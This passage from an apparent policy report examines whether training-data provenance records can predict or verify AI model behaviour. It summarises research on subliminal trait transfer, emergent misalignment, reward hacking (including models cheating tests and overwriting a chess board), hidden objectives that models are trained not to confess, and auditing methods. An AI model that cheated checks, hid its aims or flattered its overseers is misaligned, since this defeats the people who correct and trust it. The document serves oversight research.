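| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |

Most of these models were very small, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability declined. However, when students were trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* also reports that normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City between model families.

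Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student receiving the same background instructions in training and testing. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched, but in 12.9% when the researchers removed them. A reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reports producing the effect without LoRA by adjusting the training speed and using up to a million examples. The effect is evidently not confined to LoRA, but according to *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, no method can yet reliably predict which traits will pass from one model to another.

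Reading this kind of data is nearly useless to an auditor, because number sequences look alike whichever model generated them. This makes it more valuable to know which model that was. If the invented corpus's synthetic text came from a model known to cheat on tests, a regulator would have reason to check the new model for cheating, especially if the two models shared a base model. The EU template already has a field for the generating model's name.

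The name of the model that generated the data is only a rough guide to what a student model will learn from it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. A better record would therefore identify the generating model's exact version and base model, the instructions it received and the data it was trained on.

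A provenance record would also have to cover models that scored or selected the data without writing any of it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a hidden trait can reach a student that trains only on its own outputs, if a model with that trait scores them. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* describes a model that only selected data. The researchers used it to rank ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, and a student trained on the top 5% came to like owls. A developer that uses AI models to grade or filter its data should record which ones.

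More sophisticated analysis may reveal traits that reading the data does not. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites two methods from other researchers. One trains an interpreter to describe a model's hidden behaviours from the way fine-tuning changed its weights. The other recovers a teacher's trait from the data by searching for a prompt that would account for the data. An auditor would need white-box access for the first method and the data itself for the second, and a written description of the data would not help with either.

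### Narrow training data, broad misbehaviour

An auditor could see the flaw in the data that causes emergent misalignment, but would probably underestimate its effect. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model began giving malicious answers, including some about harming people or taking over the world, to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

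*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers about the same subjects did not have this effect. A record that listed "6,000 questions and answers about car maintenance" would accurately describe both the correct and the incorrect dataset.

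A developer could improve the record by including how many answers are wrong. To find out, the developer could have mechanics check a sample of the car advice, or run a security scanner on the code. The checks would have to catch subtle errors, because subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

A regulator that knew the error rate still could not tell whether a particular model would become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Another study, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found misalignment rates well under 1% in open models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on several datasets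 and found that their susceptibility spanned almost the full range of its scale. The two newest were the least susceptible, so results from 2025 may overstate the risk for some current models.

The length of training also matters. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have avoided misalignment by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Two developers could therefore use the same data and get a safe model and an unsafe one. A record can easily include the number of steps, but other influences are harder to anticipate. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that this effect was largely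 due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples.

Evidence from inside the model can fill some of this gap. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined and sometimes revealed misalignment before the model's answers did. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used such features to search a million web documents and retrieved stories about villains and domination. This search required both the model and the corpus, and the stories could not have been identified from a list of sources or the fine-tuning data.

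### Facts that no document states

A developer can remove every document that states a dangerous fact and still leave documents that together imply it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could work out an implied fact during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction from "City 50337" to well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the roughly 5,000 statements named the hidden city or its country. The model could still identify it as Paris and answer questions about what people eat there.

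In other tasks, models worked out a coin's bias from the results of individual flips, and what a mathematical function did from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task used to compare them. The researchers call the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated facts.

This matters for the biology filter because a record could accurately report that no remaining document explains how to do something dangerous, yet the model might still infer it from several documents together. Checking samples with another AI model might not reveal the problem. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt than when they trained it on them, although they did not let it reason step by step.

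Inferring how to make a pathogen is much harder than inferring where a city is. The distances to a few known cities determine where Paris is, but laboratory work involves many practical details that harmless papers may not imply. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored near chance on the harder biology test, so any hints left in their corpus did not restore much of the missing knowledge. But those models were small, and GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier, so neither experiment shows what a leading model could infer. A developer could provide better evidence by testing its filter on models of several sizes. If the larger filtered models recovered more of the missing knowledge, the regulator would know not to rely on the filter for the largest one.

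### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers now use reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding to reward answers that pass an automatic check, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains. A model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that this can happen in an otherwise well-behaved model if the reward is imperfect and training optimizes for it strongly enough.

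The reward rule alone can determine whether a model becomes misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini on questions about code, health, law and cars, using either a grader that rewarded accurate answers or one that rewarded inaccurate answers. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became broadly misaligned in many of these fields. Someone who had only a list of the questions could not tell which grader the developer had used.

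Jose and Stastny (2026) show in *Shallow Beliefs* that a small difference in training can be decisive. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems. They had made the tests incorrect so that an honest solution would fail, and their instructions hinted at ways to cheat. They then varied the rest of the training.

| Training | Did the model learn to cheat? | Did it become broadly misaligned? |
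|---|---|---|
| Tests that the model could cheat | Yes | Yes |
| The same tests, with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable | Yes | No |
| A version with the loopholes closed | No | No |
| Documents approving of cheating, then tests that the model could cheat | Yes | Yes, more than without the documents |

The documents in the last row show the risk of predicting a model's behaviour from a description of its training text. Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 of them, presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They hoped this would stop the model from associating cheating with being bad. The plan seemed to have worked before reinforcement learning, since the model spoke favourably of reward hacking even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to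 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Tice and colleagues' finding that text about well-behaved AI improves behaviour may therefore not hold for every later stage of training. Jose and Stastny cite another study in which the benefits of similar training often disappeared after further post-training.

Results also vary between experiments. Another team that Jose and Stastny cite found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. A regulator who learned that a model had been able to cheat in training would have good reason to inspect it, but could not predict what the inspection would find.

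A useful record of reinforcement learning would include the code for the checks, the instructions given to the model and the graders, the point at which training stopped, and a sample of the attempts that earned high rewards. An auditor could read those attempts to see whether the model had solved the problems or cheated, even if the developer had never noticed a loophole. With more than 100 million attempts, as in Beam's training, the auditor would need software to choose which ones to read.

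### Size, design and tools

A developer can state a model's size and architecture in a few lines, but regulators have no general rule for predicting a model's behaviour from those facts. Architecture made a large difference to memorisation in the comparison of GPT-Neo and T5, but its effect on emergent misalignment is less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research suggesting that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are less easily harmed by fine-tuning. Yet the two open models that consistently became misaligned were both mixture-of-experts models, so the researchers suspect that size matters more.

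Models can also differ for reasons that neither fact explains. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice tests could be passed on. The preference was passed on in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. Tang and colleagues found that swapping the teacher and student could greatly change how much of a preference passed between them, even when both had the same size and architecture. For effects like these, the regulator would need to test the particular model.

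Giving a model tools changes what it can do without changing its training data. The chess-playing models could cheat by overwriting the board only because the researchers had given them access to it. A model with the same tendency but without that access would be much less dangerous. If the developer of the invented corpus connected its model to a search engine a year after release, the model could look up some of what the biology filter had removed, but the provenance record would still be accurate. A regulator would need to know which tools each product gives the model and what the model is allowed to do with them, and would have to retest the model when either changed.

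## Can an outsider check that a record is true?

A provenance record is true only if the developer trained on the listed data and on nothing else. If the record lists a forum dataset, an outsider can take posts from it and look for signs that the model was trained on them. It is much harder to check that the developer used nothing else, because that covers every text not on the list, and finding no trace of one pirated novel is almost no evidence about whether the model was trained on another.

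A regulator usually has more reason to doubt the second claim. Developers gain little by listing data they did not use, but they may want to leave out pirated books, private conversations or a collection of virology papers. A court order does not fully solve the problem, because lawyers can search only the data that the developer hands over.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference relies on the fact that models usually predict a text better if they have trained on it. In the simplest test, the checker measures the model's loss on the text and treats a low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data. But predictable text, such as a standard licence notice, has a low loss even if the model never saw that particular copy, so better tests correct for predictability. Some compare the loss with that of a second "reference" model. Others compare it with how far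 the text can be compressed, or with the loss on slightly altered versions.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) evaluated five such tests on Pythia models, whose training data is public. It measured success by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

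Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the tests' poor results. First, large models are trained on most texts only about once, among a vast number of others, so each text has little effect on the model. Second, text outside the training data overlaps with text inside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared somewhere inside it, and for biomedical papers the figure was 41%. Earlier studies had reported much better results, but they often compared old texts with texts written after the model's training, so the tests may only have detected the difference in date.

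A more powerful test is LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The checker trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and compares the suspect model with both groups to see which it resembles. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well LiRA works on language models.

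| Test | Model tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone (Duan and colleagues) | 12 billion parameters | 0.513 |
| Loss compared with a reference model (Duan and colleagues) | 12 billion parameters | 0.558 |
| LiRA (Hayes and colleagues) | 85 million parameters, one pass through the data | 0.699 |
| LiRA (Hayes and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters, one pass | 0.553 |
| LiRA (Hayes and colleagues) | 140 million parameters, ten passes | 0.797 |

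Even LiRA's most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not. Half of all the candidate texts were in the data, so picking 1,000 at random would have got about 500 wrong. The last row of the table suggests that repetition makes detection easier, so the forum posts in the invented corpus, which may have appeared five times in training, would probably be easier to detect than web pages that appeared once.

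Tests work better on fine-tuning data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826. On one dataset, its test found 19.8% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If an auditor ran a test with those rates on a million documents, of which the developer had used 10,000, it would correctly flag 1,980 documents and wrongly flag 9,900, so five out of six flagged documents would be false positives. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's positive results also became much less reliable when the researchers assumed a realistic share of training texts and tested models that had not overfitted. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank texts by how likely they are to be training data.

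### Testing a whole dataset

A model may show only a faint sign of having been trained on any one document, but a clear sign across hundreds. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposed combining several tests of whether a text was in the training data and applying them to an entire dataset. The results are then compared with those for similar texts that the model cannot have seen, such as an author's unpublished drafts. The test requires grey-box access to the model's token probabilities, so a trusted third party would run it.

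In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried this method on a model with 410 million parameters that they had trained further on five known datasets. With the usual 5% limit on false positives, it detected only two of the five. Failure to detect a dataset is therefore not evidence that the developer left it out.

Shetty and colleagues designed a different test, PRISM, to provide that evidence. The checker starts with a reference model known not to have been trained on the dataset, then trains a copy of it both on the dataset and to imitate the suspect model. For each of the three models, the checker ranks the documents by how well the model predicts them. If the suspect model's ranking is closer to the reference model's than to the copy's, the suspect model probably was not trained on the dataset.

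In the main experiment, PRISM correctly cleared four models of using eight datasets, and it did not clear the model that had trained on them. But the results depend heavily on the reference model. With either of two smaller ones, PRISM wrongly cleared the trained model of using three out of four datasets. PRISM also assumes that the developer used all of a dataset or none of it, so it might miss a developer that took only the virology papers from a large archive. And it can only test for a dataset that someone has named. A developer could use PRISM to support a claim that it left out a particular archive, but no number of such tests would establish that the developer's list of datasets is complete.

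### The problem of false accusations

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership tests cannot provide convincing evidence against a commercial developer, even if they perform well in the laboratory. To show that a result is not a coincidence, the accuser has to know how the same model would have behaved without the disputed text. The accuser would have to retrain the model to find out, which is too expensive and cannot be done without the rest of the corpus.

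The usual substitutes have flaws. An accuser can check how often the test flags texts written after the model's training, but those texts differ in subject and vocabulary. An accuser can also compare a published book with its unpublished drafts, but other people quote and discuss the published version, so the test may be more likely to flag it even if the developer never copied the book.

Researchers have since tried to limit false accusations mathematically. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, offer a guaranteed limit on the expected share of accusations that are wrong. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar aim, but it relies on texts known to be outside the training data, such as recent news. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore still applies unless those texts are comparable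 with the disputed ones.

Zhang and colleagues accept a few kinds of evidence. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. After the model's release, the publisher would check how predictable the model finds the real number compared with all the other numbers it might have chosen. If the publisher makes an accusation only when the real number ranks among the top k of N possibilities, the risk of a false accusation has a firm limit:

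False positive rate ≤ k / N

With a billion possible numbers and a cut-off at the top 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. But the publisher must plan ahead, and the model must have learned the number well enough for it to stand out.

Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction of long passages as evidence, like those that Cooper and colleagues recovered from *Harry Potter*. But it is not always possible to tell which document a passage came from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed passages that a model could complete from the training data, then retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed 40% of them word for word. Shen and colleagues call membership inherently fuzzy and want definitions that make a report that data was not used more likely to be right. Developers should therefore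 have to state in the record whether "not used" also covers quotations, translations and near-copies.

### What a tokenizer reveals

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a data mixture from the tokenizer, without testing the model. Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. The tokenizer stores these merges in order, and *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses that order to estimate how common different kinds of text were in the tokenizer's training data.

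Suppose that data contained only English and code. One pair makes up 2% of all pairs in English and never appears in code, while another makes up 3% of pairs in code and never appears in English. If the tokenizer merged the English pair first, that pair must have been more common overall:

2 × English share > 3 × code share

The two shares add up to 1, so code made up less than 40% of the data. Each merge provides a limit like this, and thousands of them together can narrow the range of possible shares considerably.

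In controlled tests, the method recovered known data mixtures precisely. When applied to commercial tokenizers, it estimated that 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the training data for GPT-3.5's and Claude's tokenizers was code. The method doesn't require the developer's cooperation if the tokenizer is public.

However, the tokenizer's data may differ from the model's, because developers can build a tokenizer from a small sample or adopt an existing one. *Data Mixture Inference* found that Llama 3's tokenizer extends GPT-3.5's, so part of it reflects choices made at a different company. If the invented corpus came with a tokenizer built mostly on code, a regulator could ask why the record lists only 7.5% code, but the developer might have a good answer. The method also works only on broad categories, so it would not reveal whether the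 biology filter had worked.

### Standard formats

Companies that buy software often ask for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes efforts to extend bills of materials to AI systems, because the existing standards leave out much of what matters in them. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards for describing a dataset's source, history and permitted uses.

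If every developer used the same format, a regulator could automatically compare records and quickly find every model whose record lists a poisoned dataset, but the entries could still be false. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), researchers generated bills of materials from model cards and other information that developers had already published on Hugging Face, so any false statement in a card could pass into the bill. *AIBoMGen* (2026) points out that most mainstream training platforms produce no cryptographic evidence of what happened during training, so users have to trust the developer.

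### Committing to the corpus

A developer can provide such evidence with little effort by using hashes, short codes like the checksums in Croissant files, to commit to its corpus before training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes how to combine the hashes for a whole dataset into a structure called a Merkle tree.

For the invented corpus, the developer would first hash each of its nearly nine billion documents. It would then join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, halving the number of hashes each round. After 34 rounds, one 32-byte hash, called the root, would remain. The developer would give the root to the regulator before training began.

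An auditor could later ask for any document on the developer's list. The developer would supply the document and the 34 hashes needed to recompute the root, which total a little over a kilobyte. If the result matched the root in the regulator's files, the document was in the corpus on the day of the commitment. The auditor would not need to see any other document.

Building the hash tree takes very little computation compared with training. At 4.5 bytes per token, the corpus would take up about 54 terabytes, which a computer hashing a gigabyte per second could process in 15 hours. The model's size doesn't affect the amount of computation, because the tree covers only the data.

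If the developer sorted the hashes before building the tree, it could also prove that a given document was absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that the document's hash would fall between. The auditor would need some assurance that the sorting was correct. Even then, the proof would rule out only an exact copy, since removing a single comma changes the hash.

A cryptographic commitment fixes what a record contains but does not show that the record is true. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes the integrity of stored records from the correctness of the training computation, and a Merkle tree establishes only the first. A developer could commit to a clean corpus and train on a different one. A commitment is still useful because it stops a developer from quietly revising its list after a lawsuit or an accident. A developer that deleted a dataset, as OpenAI did with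 two collections of books, could no longer produce the documents it had committed to.

### Replaying parts of the training

To connect the corpus to the model, an auditor has to check the training itself. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper procedure:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed. The seed determines both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing any document changes both, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards that would have led to the same model.
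2. The developer saves checkpoints during training.
3. Afterwards, it gives the auditor a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order match.
4. The auditor takes a sample of documents and checks whether the model knew each one best just after the point where it supposedly trained on it.
5. The auditor looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints, retrains the model over those stretches and checks whether it arrives at nearly the same weights.

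For the fourth step, Choi and colleagues measure how well a model with weights W has memorised a document d:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

In an honest transcript, M is normally highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then slowly declines. In a transcript made by joining two training runs, the model after the join has not memorized the data from before it.

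Sampling 1% of the documents takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, plus the computation for any retraining. Choi and colleagues ran their simulated attacks mainly on a model with 124 million parameters and confirmed the memorisation pattern on models with up to 1 billion. They could detect fairly small omissions, such as a developer skipping 5% of the data it claimed to have used in one stretch of training.

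Undeclared additions are harder to detect because the auditor cannot test the model's memory of documents that are not in the transcript. Retraining a stretch would reveal that something was added, but only if the auditor chooses the right stretch. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one of 18 stretches, the change in the weights revealed it. They warn that their method would miss small additions, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

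An auditor who checks the transcript receives the model's weights, checkpoints and training code, which is more access than most auditors of models get today. This is a problem for anyone who wants records to replace access. Choi and colleagues suggest running the check on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the developer's secrets do not leak.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents software intended to let developers disclose less. The software runs alongside training and adds an entry to a signed chain at every step. Each entry contains a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. The software also immediately replays a random 1% of the steps to confirm that the declared data produced the recorded change in the weights. Outsiders can use the chain to check whether a particular text was in the training data,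 without learning how the developer trained the model.

The largest model in their experiments had 2.02 billion parameters, and the software lengthened its training by at most 19%. It detected undeclared data almost every time when the amount was large enough for meaningful poisoning and spread evenly over the run. The odds depend on how many steps the developer altered. If every altered step would fail a replay, the chance of catching at least one of k altered steps is:

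1 − 0.99ᵏ

That is about 99% for 500 altered steps, 63% for 100 and 10% for 10. Replaying more steps improves the odds but costs more.

Liu and Sharma's practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the entries, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. The program's code is scrambled to make tampering difficult, but a company with skilled engineers would have a strong incentive to try. *SciCheck* (2026) relies less on secrecy. The developer must commit to its checkpoints and data before a random number, such as one taken from the next entry in a public blockchain, determines which stretches of training a verifier will replay.

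### Secure hardware

Some processors let an outsider check what software they are running. They have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the computer's owner cannot read or alter through the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how the processor measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote auditor can check the signature before trusting the machine, a process called attestation. On recent NVIDIA systems, the protection extends to the graphics processors that do most AI computation and to the links between them.

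For the invented corpus, the training program could check each batch of documents against the Merkle root and reject any that didn't match. The chips would attest to which program ran, and the program would sign a hash of the finished weights. An auditor could then conclude that this program had produced the model from this corpus, without seeing the model or the corpus. This would be stronger evidence than any membership test can provide that the developer used no other data.

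Running a finished model inside a secure processor adds little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Training is more difficult. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside the older, more widely available kind of secure processor as often impractical, especially for large models. It proposes doing the heavy calculations on ordinary graphics processors and using the secure processor to recheck a random sample. Frontier developers train on many thousands of chips, but *Atlas* (2025), a system for tracking a model's history, left coordination between secure processors on many machines to future work.

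The auditor must also trust the manufacturer and believe that the developer has not physically tampered with the chips in its own building. Rival countries might not accept a processor that either could have compromised. Attestation shows only which program ran, so someone still has to read the code and confirm that it does not, for example, load extra data from elsewhere.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

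A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it relies on mathematics rather than trust in hardware. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, applied the idea to training. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves, without showing the auditor either one, that running the declared training procedure on the dataset produces the model.

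This is the strongest guarantee of the four, but it takes far too much computation for a large model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the computing requirements of existing systems, including Kaizen, which needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 80,957 steps in OPEN-1B's training run would take more than two years, and OPEN-1B is about a hundred times as large as that network.

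Researchers have found ways to prove narrower claims about training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model, as LoRA does. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a fine-tuned model to an approved dataset without proving the training process. Neither covers pretraining, so the developer could still hide almost all of the training data.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a model, the auditor chooses some test questions, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. The proof does not cover the training process or the data, and Liang and colleagues state that it does not guarantee a model's provenance. After timing the components separately, they estimate that the main calculations would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Zero-knowledge methods can therefore handle much larger models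 when proving how a model behaves than when proving what it was trained on. A regulator worried about dangerous biology might prefer a proof of behavior anyway, provided the test questions were good enough.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic about verifying the training itself. Their argument in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) relies on a proposed design that nobody has yet demonstrated on a frontier model.

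### Training outside the record

Even a perfect proof would cover only the training run that the developer declared. The developer of the invented corpus could list its synthetic data accurately and pass every check above, even if the model that generated the data had learned from pirated textbooks. To detect this, an outsider would need a verified record for that model and for any model that had generated data for it.

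A developer might also start from weights it had already trained in secret. Choi and colleagues' seed guards against this by fixing the starting weights, but it doesn't help if the developer openly builds on an older model that has no record.

Researchers studying how countries could verify an AI treaty have proposed detecting undeclared training by monitoring computers instead of data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes accounting for all of a developer's computing power. If the declared work uses nearly all of it, little is left for secret training or for fabricating a convincing transcript. This accounting would not catch a developer who slipped a few extra documents into a declared run, but replaying randomly chosen steps of the run might.

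Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, go further and propose placing a device on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. The devices would record hashes of everything that passed, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash for inspection in a secure facility. It would then be hard to bring in a hidden corpus without the devices recording it. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

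These plans require much more intrusive monitoring than any current disclosure law does. They also depend on replaying parts of training, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

Finally, the verified model has to be the one that people use. A developer could obtain a valid certificate for one set of weights and serve customers another. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a given answer came from a particular committed model, which would solve this problem. Without them, an auditor would have to compare the model in use with the certified one, which again requires access to the model.

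## What do auditors find with the data, and what do they find with the model?

Even a fully verified record would be useful only to the extent that auditors could learn from it. Researchers can measure this with an auditing game, in which they hide a flaw in a model, give auditors different kinds of access, and see who finds it.

### The hidden objective

At Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game, which they described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The aim they hid in their model involved reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. They invented 52 reward-model biases and trained the model on synthetic documents that presented them as real. One of these, quoted in *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The researchers then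 trained the model to exploit some of the biases. It also began to exploit others that it had not been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this aim.

Four teams, who knew neither the aim nor how the researchers had trained the model, had three days to investigate it.

| | With the training data | Without the training data |
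|---|---|---|
| With the weights | Three teams, all successful | No team |
| With queries only | No team | One team, unsuccessful |

The fastest team took about 90 minutes. The successful teams tried to trick the model into revealing itself, searched the training data, and examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into features people can label. An odd behavior or a labelled feature gives a team something to search for in the training data, and the search can lead to a synthetic document that explains the behavior.

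The game is evidence for deeper access, and is often cited as such, but the two empty cells in the table limit what we can conclude from it about data. The winners received the weights and the data together, so the result can't show which mattered more. Only one team worked without either, and it may have been unlucky. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the biases in plain words. An auditor with only the data might well have noticed thousands of documents about the preferences of reward models, but nobody tried this. An auditor with only a public summary would have learned that the developer used synthetic data.

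AI agents can replay a game, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning instead of exact wording, were key to winning. These results are better evidence that the data helped, but the success rates may be too high because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

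### Auditing without the data

Most later experiments give the auditor a model and no training data. Some use an open copy of Anthropic's model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. In a baseline test in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the copy never admitted to exploiting reward models. *Split Personality Training* also notes that outsiders can't detect the biases from the model's answers alone, because the biases are invented. For example, someone who sees chocolate in a recipe has no reason to connect it to reward models. This difficulty probably explains much of the fourth team's failure.

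Auditors may not need the data if they can see more than the model's answers. *Diff Mining* measured how fine-tuning changed the scores the copy gave to possible next tokens. The tokens with the largest changes, among them "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. This method requires the model from both before and after fine-tuning, and many developers would not hand over either version.

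In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained further not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model, made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second AI model write many opening passages for the audited model to continue.

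The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

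Some of the tools succeeded by recovering traces of the training data from the model. One made the target model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this clue to discover that the model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. An auditor with the dataset could have read those conversations directly. None of the tools in the benchmark gives the agent the training data, but Sheshadri and colleagues have released that data, so other researchers could fill the empty cells of the earlier table for 56 models.

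White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, and on the hardest models they lowered the agent's success rate. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behavior no better than agents that only read the transcript. These results count against current tools more than against white-box access itself, which also allows tests that retrain the model.

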